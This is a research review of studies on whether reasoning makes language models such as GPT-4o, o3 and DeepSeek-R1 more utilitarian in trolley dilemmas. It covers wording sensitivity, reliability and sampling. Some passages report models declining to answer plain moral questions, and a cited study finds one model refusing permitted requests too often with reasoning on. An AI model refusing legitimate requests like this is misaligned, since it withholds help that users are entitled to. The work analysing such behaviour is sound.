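Even the number of refusals depends on a judgment call. Many of GPT-4o's replies in the switch case begin with an apology and then discuss the dilemma. Like the original study, Himmelreich counted these as non-committal, which gives 13.7% refusals. Counting them as refusals gives 43.6%. If only refusals are excluded, as in the original chart, the yes rate is 35% by the first method and 54% by the second. If non-committal replies are excluded too, it is 59% either way.

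### Rewording the switch case

In a second experiment, Himmelreich tried seven wordings of the switch case and sent each model 100 requests per wording. One wording only swapped the order of the permitted answers, to "No or Yes". Two gave the full story instead of just naming the problem. Another asked whether it is morally permissible to pull the lever, and another asked "Should you" instead of "Should I".

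The last one reversed the question by asking "Should I NOT pull the lever?" The model had to answer "Yes, don't pull the lever" or "No, pull the lever". The table shows how often each model favoured pulling the lever, whichever word it used, with any non-answers in brackets.

| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% (69%) | 100% | 100% | 86% (14%) |
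| "No or Yes" | 14% (72%) | 88% | 100% | 94% (6%) |
| Story told | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% (6%) |
| Story told, "No or Yes" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% (2%) |
| "Is it morally permissible?" | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% (2%) |
| "Should you?" | 38% (3%) | 100% | 100% | 96% (4%) |
| "Should I NOT?" | 55% (44%) | 9% | 100% | 89% (11%) |

When the prompt included the story, GPT-4o said yes in all 200 requests, as did o3-mini. If GPT-4o followed a rule against killing one person to save five, it should have said no at least sometimes, since those prompts stated that the person on the side track would die. So the original gap shows how the models would probably have answered that particular message, but not that o1-mini was more utilitarian than GPT-4o in the switch case in general.

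The permissibility result is weaker evidence because people can think it is permissible to pull the lever without thinking that anyone should. GPT-4o could therefore answer that pulling the lever is permissible but decline to recommend it, without contradicting itself. The story prompts don't have this problem because they still include the question "Should I pull the lever?"

Himmelreich concludes that GPT-4o's low yes rate on the original prompt came from safety refusals triggered by the request for advice, not from a deontological commitment. He is probably right that there was no such commitment, but refusals explain only part of the low rate. In the first experiment, GPT-4o gave 303 clear yes answers and 207 clear no answers to the original prompt. Excluding non-answers, 59% were yes, compared with 100% when the prompt told the story.

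A request for advice isn't enough to cause refusals either, because the story prompts also ask for advice and GPT-4o refused none of them. The results for the "Should you" wording are even harder to explain this way, because 59 of the 100 replies were "no", only three were non-committal, and none were refusals.

GPT-4o's low rates all came from prompts that named the problem without telling the story and asked what someone should do. It seems to have had trouble giving a consistent short answer to such questions. The request for the number of deaths may have made this harder, since it doesn't specify whether to count the deaths if the person pulls the lever or if they don't. In Himmelreich's list, the story and permissibility prompts leave out that request, so they may differ from the original in more than one way.

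Results that include other developers' models also suggest that models usually pull the lever in a described switch case, with or without reasoning. All ten models in *CORDA* did so in more than 90% of runs, including Llama 3.1 8B, a small non-reasoning model, and gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model. But when saving the five meant pushing someone, nine of the ten moved towards inaction in more than half of the runs, even when the prompt explicitly put total welfare first.

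### Does reasoning make the answers more robust?

Himmelreich suggests that reasoning makes a model's answers in the switch case less sensitive to wording, and his data fit this. Among clear answers, o3-mini always favoured pulling the lever, and o3 did so at least 99% of the time with every wording. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 39% to 100% depending on the wording.

GPT-4o mini looks almost as steady as the reasoning models except when the question is reversed, so that "yes" means leaving the lever alone. It answered yes to that version in 91 of 100 replies. It may have been sticking to the word "yes" rather than favouring pulling the lever, or the double negative may have confused it. Either way, its 100% on several other wordings is poor evidence that it is utilitarian. Both reasoning models changed the word they used and kept their position, which is good evidence that they understood the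 question.

Even in the switch case, where o3's answers were consistent, it didn't always answer. Depending on the wording, 2% to 14% of its replies were non-answers, while o3-mini had none.

In the footbridge case, the pattern is nearly the opposite. GPT-4o answered no in at least 97% of replies with each of the four wordings Himmelreich tried. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini answered yes in 2% to 71% of replies, depending on the wording, and o3 in 5% to 43%. This suggests that reasoning doesn't make answers more robust in general. A simpler explanation is that a model answers consistently when nearly everything in its training favours one side, and that which side is favoured, and how strongly, varies between dilemmas.

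Reasoning might still help in the switch case by letting the model recall the story before it answers. Recalling the story could affect the reasoning models in the same way that being given the full story affects GPT-4o. We can't confirm this from these data because OpenAI hides the text of the models' reasoning. One could test the idea by asking GPT-4o to summarize the trolley problem before answering the original question.

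### The footbridge case and the missing answers

Many responses to the footbridge case were non-answers. A model that mostly refuses will have a low yes rate across all responses, whatever it would otherwise answer. The next table therefore shows, for the original prompt, how often each model answered and how often those answers were yes. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible yes rates, counting all non-answers as no or all as yes.

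| Model | Clear answers in 1,000 replies | Yes among answers | Possible yes rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (Pfeffer and colleagues) | 595 | 67% | 40% to 81% |
| o3-mini | 115 | 30% | 3% to 92% |
| o3 | 473 | 22% | 10% to 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,000 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-4o (Pfeffer and colleagues) | 890 | 0% | 0% to 11% |
| GPT-4o (Himmelreich) | 962 | 0.1% | 0.1% to 4% |

Among responses that gave an answer, the yes rate was higher for every reasoning model than for either ordinary model. This supports Pfeffer and colleagues more than the yes rates across all responses do, because in those o3-mini (3.4%) is below GPT-4o mini (7.7%). But the rates also fall with each release from o1-mini to o3-mini to o3, so they don't support the idea that models become steadily more utilitarian as their reasoning improves.

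o1-mini's rate of yes answers is higher than GPT-4o's however we count the non-answers. Even if all of o1-mini's were counted as no and all of GPT-4o's as yes, o1-mini's rate would be 40% and GPT-4o's 11%. o3's lowest possible rate is also higher than GPT-4o's highest in the replication, but by only six points. o3-mini's rate could be almost anything, depending on how its non-answers are counted.

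Selective refusal can bias the percentage of yes answers among the questions a model does answer. The percentage will be too low if refusals mostly replace yes answers, and too high if they mostly replace no answers.

Safety training could plausibly remove either "yes" or "no" answers. A restriction on violent content might stop a model from recommending the push, which would remove "yes" answers. Or a model that is reluctant to recommend killing might sometimes say no and sometimes decline to discuss it, which would remove "no" answers. In 28 of its footbridge replies, o1-mini seems to have mistaken the question for a real crisis and referred the user to mental health services. These replies are probably closer to a "no" than to a "yes".

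Himmelreich's other wordings provide some evidence about these missing answers. Each cell gives yes, no and non-answers out of 100.

| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 / 97 / 3 | 7 / 93 / 0 | 2 / 12 / 86 | 5 / 40 / 55 |
| "No or Yes" | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 2 / 46 / 52 | 6 / 66 / 28 |
| Story told | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 71 / 29 / 0 | 43 / 27 / 30 |
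| "Is it morally permissible?" | 0 / 100 / 0 | 92 / 8 / 0 | 53 / 47 / 0 | 9 / 88 / 3 |

When Himmelreich swapped only the order of the permitted answers, o3-mini refused 34 fewer times and said no 34 more times. The change for o3 was almost the same, with 27 fewer non-answers, 26 more no answers and one more yes. So many of the refusals on the original prompt may have been standing in for no answers, and the rates of 30% and 22% may be too high. (Putting "No" first might also have nudged the models towards saying it, in which case the swap would show less about the refusals.)

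By contrast, telling the story raised the yes rate to 71% for o3-mini and 43% for o3, and o3-mini stopped refusing altogether. Both ordinary models answered no every time. This is the best evidence in either study that OpenAI's reasoning models are more willing to accept the push. Even if every remaining refusal by o3 counted as a no, its yes rate would still be 43 points higher than the ordinary models'.

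The permissibility wording almost erased the effect for o3. Its non-answers fell to 3%, but only 9% of its replies were yes and 88% were no. That is strange, because anyone who thinks the push is the right choice should also think it is permissible. But only one of the two prompts tells the story, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 43% comes from the question itself.

On the same wording, GPT-4o mini said yes 92% of the time, far more often than either reasoning model. This is another reason to be careful with Himmelreich's summary that reasoning models tend to give more utilitarian answers to the footbridge dilemma across prompts. The average yes rate over the four wordings is 32% for o3-mini, 25% for GPT-4o mini, 16% for o3 and 0% for GPT-4o. Without the permissibility wording, GPT-4o mini's average drops to 2%, while o3-mini averages 25% and o3 averages 18%. His summary is reasonable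 for questions about what someone should do, but most of its support comes from the prompt that tells the story. Kahane would add that approving of the push isn't evidence of impartial concern for everyone's welfare.

### The same prompt nine days later

Himmelreich gave GPT-4o the original switch prompt in both experiments, on 5 March and 14 March. The yes rate dropped from 30% to 14%, although OpenAI's servers reported the same model version both times. If the true rate had still been 30%, fewer than one in a thousand batches of 100 independent replies would contain 14 or fewer yes answers. The "No or Yes" wording also produced 14% yes answers in the second experiment, so the low figure was probably not due to chance in one batch.

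Most of the change came from GPT-4o answering less often.

| When GPT-4o received the original switch prompt | Clear answers | Yes among answers | Plain yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 72% | 57% | 41.5% |
| 5 March 2026 | 51% | 59% | 30.3% |
| 14 March 2026 | 31% | 45% | 14% |

If the yes rate among answers had stayed at 59%, the drop in clear answers alone would have lowered the plain yes rate to about 18%, which accounts for 12 of the 16 points. The other 4 points could easily be chance, because the 45% is based on only 31 answers. The earlier fall from 41.5% to 30.3% also came entirely from fewer clear answers.

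Nobody outside OpenAI can tell why GPT-4o started answering less often. A dated version should have fixed weights, but OpenAI could still change the software and hardware that run the model, or any filters around it. Himmelreich recommends recording the system fingerprint, a code OpenAI returns with each reply to identify the configuration that produced it. If the fingerprint changed between two sessions, a change in configuration might explain why the model answered less often.

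The yes rate did not drift during the 5 March session. Himmelreich divided the 1,000 replies into four consecutive groups of 250, and their yes rates were all between 30.0% and 30.4%. This is steadier than expected, since the highest and lowest of four such groups would usually differ by about six percentage points if the replies were independent. A researcher who had looked only at that session would have had good reason to think the rate was stable.

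### A thousand replies are not a thousand respondents

A survey of 1,000 people about the switch case can represent the views of a larger population. Sending GPT-4o the same prompt 1,000 times is more like asking one person 1,000 times and erasing their memory after each answer. The replies differ because, at OpenAI's default settings, the model chooses each fragment of text at random, according to probabilities it calculates from the text so far. A thousand replies therefore give a precise estimate of how likely one model is to say yes to one prompt under the conditions of that session.

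That estimate is accurate to about three percentage points, but only for the model, prompt and date tested. GPT-4o's yes rate in the switch case changed by 16 points in nine days and differed by 86 points between wordings. A margin of error for its overall yes rate in that case would have to include both differences, making it so wide that the figure would be of little use.

The tiny p-values in the original study therefore show only that GPT-4o and o1-mini answered these prompts differently in these sessions. For the broader question of whether reasoning models differ from ordinary ones, the relevant sample size is the number of models, and the study had one of each.

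Himmelreich had two of each, which is better but still very few. When the prompt told the footbridge story, both reasoning models said yes more often than both ordinary ones. There are six ways to divide four models into two pairs, and only one of them puts the two highest yes rates in the reasoning pair. So even if reasoning had no effect, we would see this perfect split about one time in six. Adding o1-mini's result on the original prompt gives three reasoning models and two ordinary ones. Their yes rates among answers are again perfectly split, which would happen by chance one time in ten. (Even these figures assume that the models are independent of each other, but they all come from the same company and probably share a good deal of training data.)

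In the switch case, GPT-4o failed checks of what psychologists call test-retest reliability and parallel-forms reliability. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes the first as stability when researchers repeat the same test, and the second as consistency across prompts that mean the same thing. He argues that researchers need such evidence before they credit a model with a psychological trait, and that many studies of models have skipped it.

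The problem also occurs outside trolley cases. Lin describes how Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg re-examined an earlier finding that GPT models had human-like moral preferences. They found that changing only the labels of the two options, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", reversed many of those preferences.

Some of Himmelreich's wordings test reliability more strictly than others. Swapping "Yes or No" for "No or Yes" doesn't change the meaning, so any change in the answers is a failure of reliability. Asking about permissibility changes the question, and a careful person might well answer it differently. That doesn't explain all of GPT-4o's inconsistency, though, because its answers also changed from 14% yes to 100% yes when the prompt told the story of the same dilemma.

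### Data that nobody has analysed yet

Himmelreich's replication doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal yet, and Pfeffer and colleagues don't appear to have replied in print. His profile at IFFS, a Swedish research institute, lists it as a preprint from 24 March 2026. In the latest version, from July, he thanks two reviewers for *Science and Engineering Ethics*, which published the original study, so he has presumably submitted it there. He also discloses that he works with some of the original authors on an unrelated project.

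The replication file covers 31,991 requests, in which he sent the original prompts to 16 models from four companies, but his paper reports only the 10,000 or so sent to OpenAI's models. There seems to be no published analysis of the rest. They could show whether the footbridge difference exists outside OpenAI, although the original prompt is the one that produced so many refusals. He tested the other wordings only on OpenAI's models, so the file can't show whether telling the story has the same effect on other companies' models.

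Himmelreich plans to release the data when the paper is published. The data will matter more than usual because the experiments will soon be hard to repeat. OpenAI scheduled o3-mini to shut down on 23 October 2026, o3 on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027. The company may offer some developers paid access to a model after its shutdown date. Researchers without that access who want to try a new wording will have to use newer models, and they won't be able to tell whether a different result comes from the wording or the model.

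## What changes when reasoning is switched on in the same model?

Turning reasoning on in a single model changes few of its moral verdicts. Madur's study of five models appears to be the only published comparison of this kind that includes trolley cases, and between 1% and 9% of verdicts changed. All five models accepted the sacrifice in the switch case with reasoning off and on, but the published results don't settle whether three of the models did so in the footbridge case. Comparisons on other moral questions, some with newer models, have found larger effects, but not all in the same direction.

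### What fixed weights settle

Changing only the reasoning setting of one model keeps its size, training data and safety training the same. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1-mini and its replication in Himmelreich's *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI’s Models Really?* (2026) could not hold these constant.

A difference between the two settings could still come from something other than the reasoning text, because developers also train the model to answer with reasoning off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes this training in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The largest ones learned from examples with reasoning and examples without it. When a user turns reasoning off, the software starts the reply with an empty reasoning block, and the model has learned to answer directly after such a block. If the examples without reasoning happened to contain more cautious answers, the model might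 be more cautious with reasoning off, regardless of what it would have written in its reasoning.

Training a model to reason could change its answers both when reasoning is on and when it is off. To detect such a change, a researcher would need a copy of the model from before that training.

Intermediate settings, such as "low" and "high" effort, are even harder to interpret. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that the effort setting changed the length of the reasoning only modestly on most tasks, and hardly at all on arithmetic. The setting seems to act as an upper limit, while training determines how much the model writes. A study that finds no difference between low and high effort may therefore have compared two nearly equal amounts of reasoning.

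### Five models and 100 scenarios

Madur, an independent researcher, published the study in May 2026 as a preprint, without peer review. Madur also wrote its 100 scenarios. Fifteen are trolley-type cases, including the switch, footbridge and loop cases, a transplant and a ticking bomb. Another 25 concern values such as loyalty and sanctity, and ten concern current controversies such as predictive policing. The remaining 50 test consistency, using ten cases written in two wordings each and ten others written in three versions each, which vary a person's age, race, wealth or similar details. No panel of ethicists checked the scenarios, but the study compares models' verdicts only with each other, not with a correct answer.

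Each model judged every scenario three times with reasoning off and three times with it on, and the majority answer in each set of three counted as its verdict. The model also labeled each verdict with one of six ethical categories, such as "utilitarian" and "deontological".

| Model | "Off" setting | "On" setting | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts changed | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
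| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No thinking | Up to 1,024 tokens | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | None | Medium | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Minimal | Low | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Off | On | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Off | On | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Madur meant to use each company's lightest reasoning setting, but GPT-5.5 ran at medium, though it still wrote very little reasoning. The amount of reasoning differs 80-fold between Claude and Qwen, so the table can't show which models' verdicts are most sensitive to reasoning. The two models that reasoned longest also changed the most verdicts, which hints that longer reasoning changes more verdicts. But GPT-5.5 changed six times as many verdicts as Gemini with about a sixth as much reasoning.

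The prompt may have made the two settings more alike than they would be in ordinary use. In both, it told the models that they were taking part in a moral philosophy study and should analyze the scenario carefully. They had to reply with only a filled-in form, giving the verdict before the rationale. Switching reasoning on might have a different effect when someone simply asks a model for advice.

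### Which way did the trolley verdicts go?

The rates in the table count changes in both directions, and Madur doesn't report how many went each way. If all nine of Qwen's changed verdicts went from no to yes, it became much more permissive, but if five went to yes and four to no, it hardly did. Other figures in the paper show that the nine changes weren't all among the 15 trolley cases.

With reasoning off, all five models agreed on 79 scenarios, including ten of the trolley cases. With reasoning on, they still agreed on all but four of the 79. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen each disagreed with the others on a different trolley case, and GPT-5.5 disagreed with the others on a scenario about values. The models had already disagreed on the other five trolley cases with reasoning off. The appendix lists those verdicts, where "yes" means that the model called the act permissible.

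| Case, with reasoning off | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Gemini | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Loop | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-sacrifice | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Child or adults | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-driving car | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Qwen can therefore have changed at most six trolley verdicts, these five and the one on which it left the consensus. At most three can have changed to yes, because its answer was already yes in three of the cases in the table. DeepSeek gave the same five answers, so at most three of its verdicts can have changed to yes as well. GPT-5.5 could have changed more verdicts to yes, since it had answered no in four of the five cases.

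The switch case was among the unanimous scenarios, and no model departed from the others on it when reasoning was on. They can't all have changed to no together either, because Gemini changed only one verdict in the whole study, and that was the trolley case on which it stood alone. All five therefore accepted the switch in both settings. (One of Qwen's 100 scenarios is missing from the comparison, so there is a small chance that this doesn't hold for Qwen.)

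In the footbridge case, only Gemini accepted the push with reasoning off. It must also have accepted the push with reasoning on, because the only verdict it changed was in another case. Claude almost certainly refused in both settings. It also changed only one verdict, apparently in one of the reworded pairs, because its two answers matched in all ten pairs with reasoning off and in nine with it on.

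The remaining three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Qwen, all refused the push with reasoning off, so they could only have changed towards accepting it. With reasoning on, between one and four of the five models accepted it. Reasoning therefore had anywhere from no visible effect on the footbridge case (if one accepted) to a large effect (if four did). The 2,963 raw replies would settle this. Madur says they were released with the paper, but a public copy seems hard to find.

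Even those replies would give only a rough answer, because three per setting are too few to detect anything but a very large shift. Suppose reasoning raised a model's chance of accepting the push from 0% to 40%, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and o1-mini. The chance of at least two yes replies out of three would then be 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or 35%, so a majority vote would miss the change about two times in three.

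### How many of the changes are chance?

Some verdicts would have changed even if reasoning had no effect, because models don't always give the same answer to the same request. The three replies differed on zero to seven of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and setting.

Chance alone could produce up to about five changed verdicts in a model that gave mixed replies to seven scenarios. If a model is equally likely to say yes or no to a scenario, its three replies will be mixed 75% of the time, and two separate sets of three will have different majorities 50% of the time (7 × 0.50 / 0.75 ≈ 4.7). Madur doesn't say which models had seven mixed scenarios and which had none, so we can't subtract the changes expected by chance from each model's rate. Running the "off" setting twice and counting the changes between the two runs would have given this baseline.

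The ethical labels are noisier than the verdicts. They varied between identical requests on 4 to 22 scenarios, and models choose from six labels but only two verdicts. Madur concludes that reasoning changes a model's description of its rationale more often than its verdict. The labels did change more often, but they probably would between two runs with the same setting too.

Chance may also explain part of the study's most positive result. On the 21 scenarios where the five models had disagreed with reasoning off, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 out of 10 to 6.7 with it on (p = 0.026). Because these scenarios were selected for disagreement, agreement could have risen somewhat on a second run even without reasoning. Over all 100 scenarios, agreement barely changed. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.78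 with reasoning off and 0.79 with it on.

Madur warns that this was one of about 20 comparisons and would not stay significant after correcting for that number. There is also reason to doubt the result because the scenarios were chosen because the models disagreed on them in one set of replies. Some of that disagreement was probably chance, so a new set would tend to show more agreement even if reasoning had no effect. More agreement also doesn't imply more utilitarian verdicts, since the models could equally have converged on rejecting the sacrifice.

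### Do the labels become more utilitarian?

The labels moved slightly in the direction Greene's theory would suggest, but no model's change was statistically significant. DeepSeek labeled 43% of its verdicts utilitarian with reasoning off and 48% with it on, while its deontological share went from 46% to 47%. GPT-5.5's utilitarian share rose from 30% to 34% and its deontological share from 41% to 43%, while less common labels such as contractualism declined. The other three models hardly changed.

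The models chose these labels after giving their verdicts. Samway and colleagues found that explanations written after a choice focus more on consequences than reasoning written before it, so the utilitarian shares may be too high in both settings.

Madur also checked whether the labels match the reasoning traces by counting words such as "duty" and "greatest good". The labels matched in at least 90% of the usable traces from DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini, 58% from GPT-5.5, and 24% from Claude, for which only 25 traces contained any of the words. The high figures don't show that the ethical theories influenced the verdicts, because the form asks for an ethical label, and a model that reasons about which label to choose will use these words anyway.

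### The dog and the e-book reader

With newer models and a different kind of choice, reasoning usually had a clearer effect. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, wrote 285 prompts in which one event affects both an object and a person or animal, but only the object is likely to be harmed. In one, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of clean water when an e-book reader falls in. The model has to say which it would deal with first, and is told that the other will stay in the water for another minute. Four human raters never chose the person or animal first, but models often did.

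The researchers ran each prompt four times at each of a model's reasoning settings. The table shows how often the models dealt with the person or animal first at the lowest and highest settings tested.

| Model | Lowest setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% | 7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 18% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 17% | 5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 44% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7% | 8% |
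| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% | 28% |
| dots3-note-prev | 32% | 18% |

With reasoning switched on, seven of the eight models moved towards preventing the greater damage. The effect did not grow steadily with reasoning effort. The share of cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol put the person or animal first dropped from 31% to 6% at its "low" setting, and the four higher settings lowered it by only another three or four points. MiniMax M3 put the person or animal first slightly more often at "low" than with reasoning disabled.

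The results suggest that reasoning helps models notice when the rule "living things first" has no point. They don't show that reasoning makes a model more willing to hurt someone, because rescuing the e-book reader does the dog no harm. A strict deontologist could make the same choice, so it would be a stretch to call this a utilitarian shift.

Li and colleagues also cut the reasoning off after 64, 128 or 256 tokens, and in this test more reasoning had the opposite effect on the same model. They used eight scenes in which models often put the person or animal first. Qwen3.5-27B did so 66% of the time with its full reasoning, compared with 28% to 38% when the reasoning was cut short. In these scenes, then, the later part of the reasoning led the model away from the larger consequence. The eight scenes aren't typical, since the researchers chose them because the models' answers were so lopsided.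 Interrupting a model halfway is also different from giving it a lower reasoning setting, at which it may plan a shorter argument.

### Kidneys, animals and moral instructions

When every option saves the same number of people, reasoning can make models more egalitarian. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave seven models, with reasoning off and on, cases in which two patients need the same kidney and one of them has, for example, drunk heavily. The model could choose either patient or a random draw. Most people favour the patient whose behaviour did not contribute to the illness, but the models chose the random draw 81.5% of the time with reasoning off and 88.0% with it on. Two models account for most of the rise. Samway's classification counts choosing at random as a deontological reason, so this small shift goes against the idea that reasoning always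 makes models favour calculating outcomes. But every option here saves exactly one life, so the result has little bearing on cases where the numbers differ.

The largest effects come from *HarvestBench* (2026), a test of whether models acting as agents will give something up to avoid killing animals. Some runs included an instruction to act morally.

With the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 killed animals in 4.5% of encounters with reasoning on and 94.3% with it off. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 5.4% and 60.9%. Without the instruction, both models killed animals more than 90% of the time even with reasoning on, and turning it off raised the rate by at most eight percentage points. So reasoning mainly helped these models apply a value given in the prompt, and seems to have produced little concern for animals by itself. More reasoning made no difference to Claude Opus 4.8, perhaps because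 it already followed the instruction.

If trolley cases work the same way, the effect of turning reasoning on could depend on what the prompt says. Reasoning might make a model accept the push more often if the prompt tells it to minimize deaths, and less often if the prompt tells it to respect people's rights. Madur's prompt didn't name a value to apply, which may be one reason so few verdicts changed.

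*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) separates the effect of moral reasoning from that of merely writing more text. Researchers asked two models to think about what was at stake before acting in situations that pressured them to violate a norm. This moved the models' choices towards what they themselves judged right, more than an unrelated task of the same length did. For one of the models, OLMo-3, just naming the norm lowered the probability of a violation by 2.5 percentage points. That was about a third of the full effect, which was therefore about eight points. However, only 8% of OLMo-3's reasoning finished within the 512-token limit, so the eight-point figure mostly describes decisions made after the reasoning was cut off. The researchers prompted the models to reason instead of using a built-in setting, but the control task would be just as useful in a study of trolley cases.

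By contrast, in an informal test posted on the forum LessWrong, *how does reasoning affect ethical moral task results*, accuracy on moral benchmarks fell as reasoning increased. Like Flan-PaLM's lower score under step-by-step prompting, this drop doesn't show whether the answers became stricter or more lenient.

### Reasoning can also change refusals

None of these studies reports how often the same model accepts the push with reasoning off and with it on, and no other published study seems to either. Anyone measuring this will have to count non-answers separately in each setting, because reasoning can change how readily a model refuses. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) tested this with requests that models should refuse and requests that they should not. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply too readily, while GPT-OSS-20B moved towards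 refusing too much.

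## Does the shift appear in DeepSeek-R1, other models and other dilemmas?

Outside OpenAI's models, there is little evidence that reasoning makes a model more willing to sacrifice someone. In car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 saved the larger group slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model closest to it, but nobody seems to have published how often R1 would push the man off the footbridge. Studies of other models mostly compare something other than reasoning. The clearest shift towards accepting harm appears when several copies of a model discuss a dilemma, which is different from one model reasoning alone.

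### DeepSeek-R1 and the Defining Issues Test

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) studied R1's reasoning traces on many kinds of task and used the Defining Issues Test for moral questions. This questionnaire is based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral thinking develops in stages. Each item is a story ending in a question, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Respondents rate how much each of 12 considerations matters, then answer yes, no or can't decide.

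The score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on which considerations respondents find important. Low scores reflect an emphasis on self-interest and returning favours, middling scores on social convention, and high scores on universal rights and principles. One person might say the man should steal the drug because a life matters more than property, and another might say he shouldn't because everyone has rights that nobody may override. Both could get the same high score because both appeal to universal principles. Similarly, a utilitarian and a deontologist could both score highly but disagree about the footbridge, so the test doesn't measure willingness to sacrifice one person to save others.

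R1 scored 35 in English and 29 in Chinese. GPT-4, which isn't a reasoning model, scored about 56 and 49 in earlier studies. Marjanović and colleagues infer that reasoning doesn't make R1 rely more on universal principles. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because R1 and GPT-4 come from different companies and differ in much more than reasoning. A score for DeepSeek-V3 would have been more useful.

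### English and Chinese

The researchers also gave R1 four dilemmas in which personal and social commitments conflict, and read its reasoning in Chinese and English. They found that in Chinese, R1 tended to favour minimizing collective harm and put professional duty above personal trust, while in English it tended to favour minimizing harm to individuals and put personal trust first.

This is the closest their study comes to sacrificial dilemmas. If R1 gives more weight to collective harm in Chinese, it might also accept more sacrifices in Chinese. But the finding is the researchers' impression of a small number of replies, and it conflicts with their statement that R1 put professional fidelity above kindness and autonomy in both languages.

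R1 also reasons much less in Chinese. On a set of questions about cultural values, its English reasoning was usually 500 to 700 tokens long, while in Chinese it often wrote none. Comparing R1's answers in the two languages therefore partly compares more reasoning with less. If the concern for collective harm is real, it appeared in the language in which R1 reasons less, but we would expect the opposite if reasoning made models more utilitarian. Culture is a simpler explanation. When asked in Chinese whether a fictional country should share its clean energy technology with a hostile neighbour, R1 brought up China's policies, although the question never mentioned China.

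R1 and GPT-4 both scored six points lower on the test in Chinese than in English, so reasoning isn't needed to explain the gap either.

Language also affects models' choices in car dilemmas. *Pull or Not to Pull?* cites a 2024 study by Zhijing Jin that tested 19 models in 112 languages and found ethical inconsistencies. That study didn't vary the amount of reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning has the same effect in every language.

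### R1 against DeepSeek-V3

R1 and V3 are a better-matched pair than GPT-4o and o1-mini. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model, so they have the same size and initial training data. To make R1, the company trained that base model on about 600,000 examples of reasoning and 200,000 other examples, and then used reinforcement learning, which included safety training. The two models therefore differ in more than reasoning, but in fewer ways than most pairs.

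Samway and colleagues tested this pair on their car dilemmas. They also compared two of Meta's Llama models with *distilled* versions, which DeepSeek made by training the Llama models on text written by R1. In each row, the ordinary model comes first and the reasoning model second.

| Models | Larger group saved | Score for reasons (−1 deontological, +1 consequentialist) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 94% and 96% | 0.09 and 0.05 |
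| Llama 3.1 70B and its distilled version | 74% and 99% | −0.12 and −0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its distilled version | 58% and 87% | −0.08 and 0.26 |

R1 and V3 differ by only two percentage points in how often they saved the larger group, or about six of the 320 dilemmas with unequal groups. V3 already saved the larger group 94% of the time, so R1 had little room to go higher. R1's reasons were slightly less consequentialist than V3's, and none of the study's other five pairs showed a shift in that direction.

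The distilled models changed much more, but Llama 3.1 8B started out saving the larger group only 58% of the time, not much more often than chance. Training on R1's text may have taught it to read both options and compare the numbers, without changing how it weighs lives against other considerations. That can't fully explain the shift, because its reasons also became much more consequentialist. The 70B model's reasons hardly changed, even though it saved the larger group 25 percentage points more often.

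The ordinary models also reasoned before choosing, so V3's 94% is its rate after step-by-step prompting. Training to reason therefore added very little beyond what prompting achieved with V3, at least in dilemmas where the car has to hit someone.

Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 gives out harmful information more readily than V3. A test comparing the two models on the footbridge dilemma would therefore also have to separate differences in how often they refuse to answer from differences in their verdicts.

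### Pulling levers in 27 absurd cases

*Pull or Not to Pull?* also included R1 and V3 among the 14 models from six companies that it tested on the Absurd Trolley Problems, an online game. The game's first level is the ordinary switch case, where 73% of about 15 million human votes were for pulling the lever. All the models pulled it too, with or without reasoning. Madur likewise found that DeepSeek-V3.1, a later model, accepted pulling the lever with reasoning on and off. So there is no sign that DeepSeek's models need to reason before they accept pulling the lever, and reasoning can't make a model more willing if it already says yes.

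The researchers compared versions of a few models with and without reasoning. This is a second such comparison using trolley cases, in addition to Madur's. The required format put the answer before the explanation, so the versions without reasoning answered directly. Reasoning raised the share of "pull" answers by seven percentage points for both Qwen and Gemini (from 59% to 66% for Qwen).

The researchers describe this as an increase in utilitarian actions, but many of the 27 cases don't involve sacrificing someone else. In one, pulling the lever saves five people from a trolley but destroys the *Mona Lisa*. In others, the player loses their life savings or their life. Even a strict deontologist could destroy a painting to save five people. A higher average over such cases could mean that the model became more willing to kill, more generous, or just more inclined to pull levers.

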